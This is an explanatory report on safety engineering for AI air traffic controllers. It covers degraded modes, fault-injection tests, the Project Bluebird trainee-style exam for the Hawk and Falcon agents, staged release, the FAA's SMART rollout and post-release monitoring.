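If an AI controller freezes, airliners keep moving at 15 km a minute. They can circle, but that uses fuel and needs empty airspace. A helicopter can usually land, and a small drone can come down where it is, though that may be on a road. A missile in flight can't circle or land. The AI controller therefore needs degraded modes, which are planned ways of working with less information or fewer functions.

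### Four degraded modes

| Mode | When to use it | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen spacing | Data still arrives, but late or less accurately | The AI controller increases the separation minimum in the affected area | Data has stayed within normal limits for 10 minutes |
| Stop new entries | The sector has more traffic than its remaining equipment or staff can handle | Departures wait on the ground, and neighbouring sectors hold or reroute traffic | The human controller reopens the sector |
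| Keep the last safe clearances | Instructions no longer reach aircraft reliably | Crews fly the last plan they acknowledged, which ends in a holding area | Two-way contact returns, or the plan expires |
| Hand over by sector | The AI controller's own output is suspect | Human controllers take over one sector at a time | A person approves the AI controller's return |

New launches should wait in all four modes, except for defensive missiles under the commander's separate ranking.

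When radar data arrives late, an AI controller needs time to widen the spacing between aircraft. In the earlier example of an airliner turning the wrong way, the gap shrank at 125 metres per second. If the data arrives 25 seconds later than usual, the aircraft can come another 3.1 km closer before anyone notices, so the minimum separation grows from 9.3 to 12.4 km. An aircraft that slows by 10 metres per second needs more than five minutes to open that extra space behind the one ahead. Moving alternate aircraft up or down 1,000 feet takes about a minute if those levels are free, so the AI controller should try changing heights first.

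The wider spacing also cuts a route's capacity by a quarter. An attacker who can't cause a collision could still slow a whole operation by triggering the wider spacing. The AI controller should widen spacing only where it has evidence of a problem, and a person should review the change regularly.

Stopping entries to one sector can shift the problem to its neighbours. If every sector closes its borders at once, aircraft already in the air have nowhere to go. Departures should stop first because aircraft on the ground can wait safely. A sector can then refuse airborne traffic only if a neighbour confirms that it has room.

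A clearance that was safe at noon can become unsafe if it leads through a launch column that opens at 12:10. The AI controller should let crews keep only clearances that it has already checked against each other, as Agent Mallard does when it simulates 15 minutes without radio. The controller should not change one aircraft's route while the others can't receive new routes. Each clearance should also expire while the aircraft still has enough fuel to land.

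**Handing over to a human controller requires less traffic.** Suppose the AI controller is handling 20 aircraft in a sector, and one human controller can safely handle 12. If aircraft take 10 minutes to cross the sector and are evenly spread, two leave every minute. If no new aircraft enter, traffic falls to 12 in four minutes. Handing over all sectors at once would overload every human controller and leave no neighbour free to help. Starting with the quietest sector creates room for traffic from the next. If the software is sending dangerous instructions, four minutes is too long to wait, so extra staff or the run-time assurance backup must handle the excess traffic.

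### A test schedule

The schedule below is illustrative. Testers should use simulators and a copy of the network that has no connection to live traffic. For each fault, the pass criterion must be a result that an observer can time or count.

| Week | Injected fault | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One aircraft's position reports stop | The display marks the track as old within 10 seconds, and the closed airspace around it grows |
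| 1 | Twenty aircraft report the same false position | Radar positions replace them within 30 seconds, and no aircraft receives an instruction based on a false conflict |
| 1 | One reported position drifts by 10 metres per second | The alarm comes before the error exceeds 1.5 km |
| 2 | One clock runs 10 seconds slow | The alarm comes within a minute, and the software stops using that clock |
| 2 | A returning friendly jet stops answering IFF | The track shows as unknown, never hostile, and every weapon crew in range gets a warning within 10 seconds |
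| 2 | One flight plan crashes the primary software | The backup never receives that plan and resumes work on the others within a minute |
| 3 | A router sends 250 connection attempts a second | Urgent instructions still arrive within 5 seconds, and staff find and block the source within 5 minutes |
| 3 | Instructions go out, but no replies come back | The software treats them as not received and holds any launch that depends on them |
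| 3 | A neighbouring sector fails but still shows as working | No aircraft enters without a live reply from that sector |
| 4 | The network alarm fails | A separate alarm reports the loss within a minute |
| 4 | Satellite interference and radio failure begin together | The right degraded mode starts within 30 seconds, with no loss of separation |
| 5 | All faults end at once | Sectors return to normal one at a time, and no aircraft receives two conflicting instructions |

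*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA described about 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds during the November outage, so the test rate of 250 a second matches the upper end of that range. Testers should keep increasing the rate until the network fails, so that operators know how much margin they have.

To show with 95% confidence that the AI controller fails a test less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. At 20 minutes a run, twelve such tests would take 1,200 hours, or five days on ten simulators. Tests that need human controllers are slower, and thirty runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The human tests should therefore concentrate on friendly jets that don't answer IFF and on sector handovers.

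Random timing would make many of these tests too easy. Testers should also start each fault at the worst moment they can find, for example while one sector is handing an aircraft to another or 10 seconds after a launch crew receives clearance. The staff on duty shouldn't know whether a fault is coming or which one.

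## Examining the AI controller with human experts and releasing it in stages

The tests so far measure an AI controller against limits its developers could write down. Experienced human controllers also judge things that are hard to quantify, such as whether an instruction would still be safe if the next one never arrived. A British project has tried to include that judgement by giving AI agents much the same practical exam as trainee controllers.

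### Machine Basic Training

The exam comes from Project Bluebird, which is also developing Agent Mallard. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the exam, which is called Machine Basic Training and is based on the five-month course that NATS gives new trainees.

On that course, trainees study theory in a classroom and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, while someone else plays the pilots. The exercises are set in Medway, a fictional sector. UK regulations determine what the course must teach, and NATS maps each legal requirement to a lesson or test. Instructors can assess 39 of the resulting objectives, such as "Identify separation problems", by watching a trainee control traffic. Trainees also take written and oral exams on subjects such as aviation law, but the machine version leaves out these exams.

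Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees. In the exam, an agent controls three 30-minute simulations in BluebirdDT, the computer model of UK airspace. An instructor watches each run, grades each area of competence on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

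A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, though a repeated one may.

### Hawk and Falcon

Two prototype agents have taken the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising level sooner. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, tries many variations and concentrates on the kinds that score best.

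In this table, "pass" means that the assessor marked the area satisfactory:

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Falcon did well because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. In Hawk's first exam, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In the second exam, every aircraft left the sector at the right level.

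Neither agent passed, because both failed on safety every time. However, in comments on both agents, the assessor recorded no losses of separation. Hawk failed because it gave one unsafe instruction and six times did not "ensure" separation, meaning that its instructions would not have kept aircraft apart without a further instruction.

Suppose two airliners at the same level are predicted to pass 6 nautical miles apart. A program that only counts losses of separation would record a success, because the minimum is 5 nautical miles. But as calculated earlier, such a pair can still have a one-in-five chance of coming closer than that. An instructor would expect the trainee to put one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other, so that they stay apart even if the wind changes or a radio fails. An approver who looked only at losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score.

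Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to this exam. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had read detailed comments on the first round before they changed the software. Examiners should use new exercises for each attempt.

### How far instructors agree

An exam graded by judgement is useful only if examiners tend to agree. To test this, Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of human trainees with recordings of agents and had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A related measure of agreement across the whole group was 0.64. Both figures were far higher than those from randomly shuffled scores, and instructors graded agents as consistently as they graded people.

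The researchers describe this as strong agreement, but at 0.59 one instructor could still pass a run that another would fail. By the standard formula for averaging raters, the combined grades of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81 with those of another three. A panel of at least three for each run therefore seems worthwhile when the result decides whether software may handle traffic.

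The simulator also has to reproduce the exercises accurately. The team replayed 46 trainee sessions in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths with those from the college simulators. In every exercise, more than 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically of their original paths. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure the differences had not created or removed a conflict.

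### Why a pass would not be a licence

The machine exam omits communication and human factors, two of the six areas covered in the human course. Agents send text commands from a fixed list, so they never have to speak clearly or notice when a pilot reads back the wrong level. They can also send several instructions at once, which is impossible on a shared radio frequency. At Washington, a blocked transmission cut out most of a warning, and the exam does not test how an agent would handle that.

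Agents also don't have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, warn crews about nearby traffic or manage aircraft without transponders, and the examiners can switch off the wind. Some of these exclusions are reasonable for research, but aircraft without transponders are normal in military airspace. An exam for an AI controller there would need examiners from the Army's air-ground cells as well as civil instructors, and exercises with artillery fire, lost drones and late launches.

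A human trainee who passes the basic course must still complete more advanced courses and then handle live traffic under supervision before NATS lets them work a sector alone. Three runs total only an hour and a half, so they can reveal poor technique but provide almost no information about rare failures, which need the statistical evidence described earlier. Carvell and colleagues present the exam as a way to guide development, and they plan to discuss more formal assurance with the regulator.

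### From replay to limited action

An AI controller that passes its exam and its technical tests can move towards live traffic in five steps. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed to start | Stop if | How to go back | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | Completed proofs and simulations | The software misses a conflict and nobody can explain why | Return it to the developers | Developer's head of safety |
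| Shadow mode | 1,000 sector hours of replay, including the worst days on record | Any output reaches a live system, or the software misses a conflict less than 2 minutes away | Disconnect its data feed | Head of the control unit |
| Advice in one sector | Nine weeks in shadow mode and a pass in every area of an expert exam | A human controller accepts a dangerous suggestion, or staff can't keep up with the advice | Switch off the advice display | Unit head, and the civil regulator or airspace control authority |
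| Wider advice | Six months of results, with safety no worse than in similar sectors without the software | Late conflict alerts rise in any sector | Withdraw it from that sector, or from all if they share the cause | The same officials, and the head of each new unit |
| Limited action | A year of advice, a tested run-time monitor and a rehearsed return to human control | The software sends one unsafe instruction, or the monitor exceeds its limit on switches to the backup | Stop new entries, then hand over sector by sector | The same officials, and whoever answers for the crews exposed |

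**Replay** of recorded traffic is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but the recorded aircraft follow the human controller's instructions, not the software's. Suppose a controller climbed an aircraft at 10:02 to avoid a conflict at 10:10. The conflict never happens in the recording, so the test can't show whether the software would have detected it. Testers have to remove the 10:02 instruction and simulate what follows. They also have to give the software only the data available at the time, because a corrected weather record would make its forecasts look better than they would have been in live use.

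**Shadow mode** means running the AI controller on live data without letting its output affect traffic. Live data includes the late, missing and contradictory reports that tidy recordings often lack. The human controllers on duty shouldn't see the AI's output, because it could influence their decisions and make them look more like the AI's. When the AI and the human choose differently, expert reviewers should compare the two choices without knowing who made each one. A sector that averages 20 aircraft at a time takes about nine weeks to accumulate the 30,000 flight hours used as a target earlier.

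Nobody flies the software's plans in shadow mode, so that stage can't show how crews and human controllers respond to them. The first stage in which the software gives advice tests this, and it should take place in a sector where staff could easily work without the software. Different kinds of traffic should also be added one at a time, with weapons last.

For rare flights, approvers should require a minimum number of flights in shadow mode rather than a fixed number of weeks. If a range has six hypersonic flights a year, nine weeks of shadow mode will include about one. Until the minimum is reached, a person should approve every closure.

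**Limited action** should begin with changes that are easy to reverse, such as small speed adjustments more than 10 minutes before a conflict. Developers have little experience to draw on. According to Carvell and colleagues, the system that has come closest to automating controllers' decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on hand-written methods.

The person who approves each stage of the release should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date. Each approval should cover one software version, one area and one list of traffic types, so that nobody can later extend an approval for airliners to drones.

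### The FAA's SMART rollout

The FAA's SMART system is a current example of staged release, although it only plans traffic flow. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them.

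The FAA originally planned a cautious rollout. SMART would start in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, and the FAA would expand it as it validated the process, according to Broderick in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began limited use around Washington's three main airports. "We slow roll this," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, as quoted in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

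The 90-day validation period was due to end on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, after 50 days. The agency reported that the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

The FAA holds that SMART can't endanger the separation of aircraft because it doesn't perform that task. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer beside existing systems and says that controllers remain responsible for separation. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, likewise says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine never makes a decision.

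Lawmakers objected mainly to the lack of evidence. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked who had approved SMART for operational use, whether anyone had signed a safety risk document, and whether the FAA had skipped any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked how the software performed with degraded data, how staff recorded overrides, and what results would count as success after 90 days. They wanted the FAA to pause SMART until it answered. The following week, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the safety work and performance measures, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

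Two dozen House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" in a second letter on 24 November and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The FAA therefore launched the system without help from the union whose members handle the resulting traffic, though the union did not say in that statement that SMART is unsafe.

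FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region, and that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, replied that if SMART had no role in tactical control, the labour groups should be saying so too, but that he was hearing the opposite.

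Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks showed that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named none, but he mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project and repeated that the tool was separate. Johnson worried that officials were beginning to "confuse speed with progress", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reported.

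Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. The FAA could test this claim by replaying that day's data. It should also replay days when no storm came, to see how often SMART would have sent flights on needless detours.

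A day later, Duffy defended a $50.1 billion funding request before the Senate. The request includes $600 million for strategic traffic flow tools, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*. Two senators asked for a written update before 18 December on the auditor's recommendations about the wider modernisation programme, whose costs and schedule the auditor had criticised, rather than on SMART specifically. As of early December, no results from SMART's validation appear to be public.

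SMART only advises on traffic flow, and the FAA can switch it off and return to its existing tools. Those are good reasons for a lighter process, but they don't explain why the agency expanded SMART before its own trial ended and without publishing the results. Because of the expansion, the FAA also no longer has a centre without SMART to compare with the others.

### What delay savings show about safety

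The FAA's figures suggest that SMART can find shorter routes that people are willing to use. But they cover fewer than four flights a day, and Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA didn't explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. Controllers often give shortcuts without SMART. If those would have saved these flights 8 minutes, the software saved only 2. The FAA also didn't say how often facilities rejected SMART's advice or whether the shorter routes delayed other flights.

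The savings are almost no evidence that SMART is safe. If each of the 180 rerouted flights lasted two hours, they totaled 360 flight hours. Even if SMART had made those flights a thousand times more dangerous than the international target allows, the chance of an accident in that time would be only about one in 550.

Rerouting flights can also increase savings while reducing safety. Suppose SMART moves six flights from a congested sector to a shorter route through a sector that already has ten. Each flight saves 10 minutes, but one human controller now has 16 aircraft, more than the safe limit of 12 in the earlier example. Software described as "separate" can therefore still affect the separation between aircraft, because it changes how much traffic controllers receive.

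To detect this, the FAA would need to record the peak number of aircraft in each sector that receives rerouted flights, along with conflict alerts and requests for extra staff. With SMART in all 22 centres, the FAA can still compare times when managers accepted its advice with times when they declined it. That comparison is weaker because managers may accept advice mostly when traffic is light.

### Monitoring after release

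Overrides are the easiest thing to count after release and among the easiest to misread. Suppose two sectors each receive 1,000 suggestions in a month, and staff reject 10 in each:

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions | 10 | 100 |
| Bad suggestions that staff rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Good suggestions that staff rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad suggestions that staff accepted | 1 | 90 |

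Staff in sector A received good advice and caught nearly all of the mistakes, while staff in sector B accepted nine out of ten bad suggestions. A report that gave only the override rate would make the two sectors look identical.

To tell the two sectors apart, experts have to review a random sample of the suggestions that staff accepted. In 100 accepted suggestions from each sector, they would expect to find about nine bad ones in sector B and probably none in sector A. Response times also help, because a person needs about 9 seconds to understand a conflict and decide, by the earlier estimate. A controller who usually accepts advice in 2 seconds is probably not checking it.

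A high override rate is ambiguous too, because staff may be rejecting good advice that is unfamiliar. Staff should therefore be able to log a reason with one tap. The log should also record suggestions that expired before anyone answered, since those were neither accepted nor overridden.

Near misses are too rare to give a quick warning. If a region normally has four losses of separation a month, it will have six or more in about one month in five by chance. Late conflict alerts are more common, so a real increase is easier to tell from chance. If the region normally has 40 a month, chance would produce 60 or more in only about one month in 500. Staff also need to be able to report close calls without fear of punishment, so the reports of retaliation at the FAA would matter if true.

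A rise in plan changes can reveal a problem before any aircraft come close to each other. If the average flight received one change in the first month and two in the sixth, something in the traffic, the data or a neighbouring planner has probably changed, even if every flight is still within its limit.

**Data drift** means that live data has come to differ from the data used to build and test the software. If a unit receives a helicopter faster than those in the training data, the share of flights outside the tested range might rise from 1% to 10% in a week. The AI controller should count such flights and compare each predicted position with the actual one a few minutes later, because prediction errors appear long before an accident.

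Drift can also come from data suppliers. If each of 200 data streams changes its format or coverage once every two years, one of them changes about every four days. Nobody can repeat a full approval that often, so the software needs automatic checks on all the streams and a tested way to work without any one of them.

| What to monitor | Illustrative trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions, sampled by experts | More than 1 bad suggestion in 300 | Pause advice of that type and retrain staff or fix the software |
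| Time taken to accept | Half of responses under 3 seconds | Reduce the number of suggestions and review staffing |
| Losses of separation | Any that followed the software's advice | Return that sector to shadow mode until investigators find the cause |
| Late conflict alerts | 50% above the usual monthly number | Reduce traffic and investigate |
| Plan changes per flight | Twice the average of the first month | Check the data and the neighbouring planners |
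| Flights outside the tested range | More than 2% in a week | Use fixed rules with larger margins for those flights |

### Re-approval after updates

An approval should apply only to the version that passed, but sending every small correction through the whole process would take more than a year and discourage developers from fixing faults. The size and type of the change should determine where it starts again:

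| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Layout or wording of the display | Timed tests with staff, then advice in one sector |
| A priority ranking that testers have already approved | No restart, but log who switched it and when |
| A new or altered data stream | Shadow mode |
| A retrained model | Replay, then shadow mode beside the old version |
| A new type of traffic | Replay, with new exam exercises |
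| An urgent security fix | Replay of the worst days, with human controllers or the fixed-rule backup in charge until it passes |

Running the old and new versions side by side saves experts much of the review work. If the versions differ on 200 of 40,000 suggestions, experts can concentrate on those 200, but they should still sample the rest because both versions may make the same mistake. The old version should stay installed for several months so that staff can return to it within minutes. Staff should rehearse the switch, because the old version may not be able to read stored flight plans if the update changed their format, and without a rehearsal they would discover this while aircraft were in the air.
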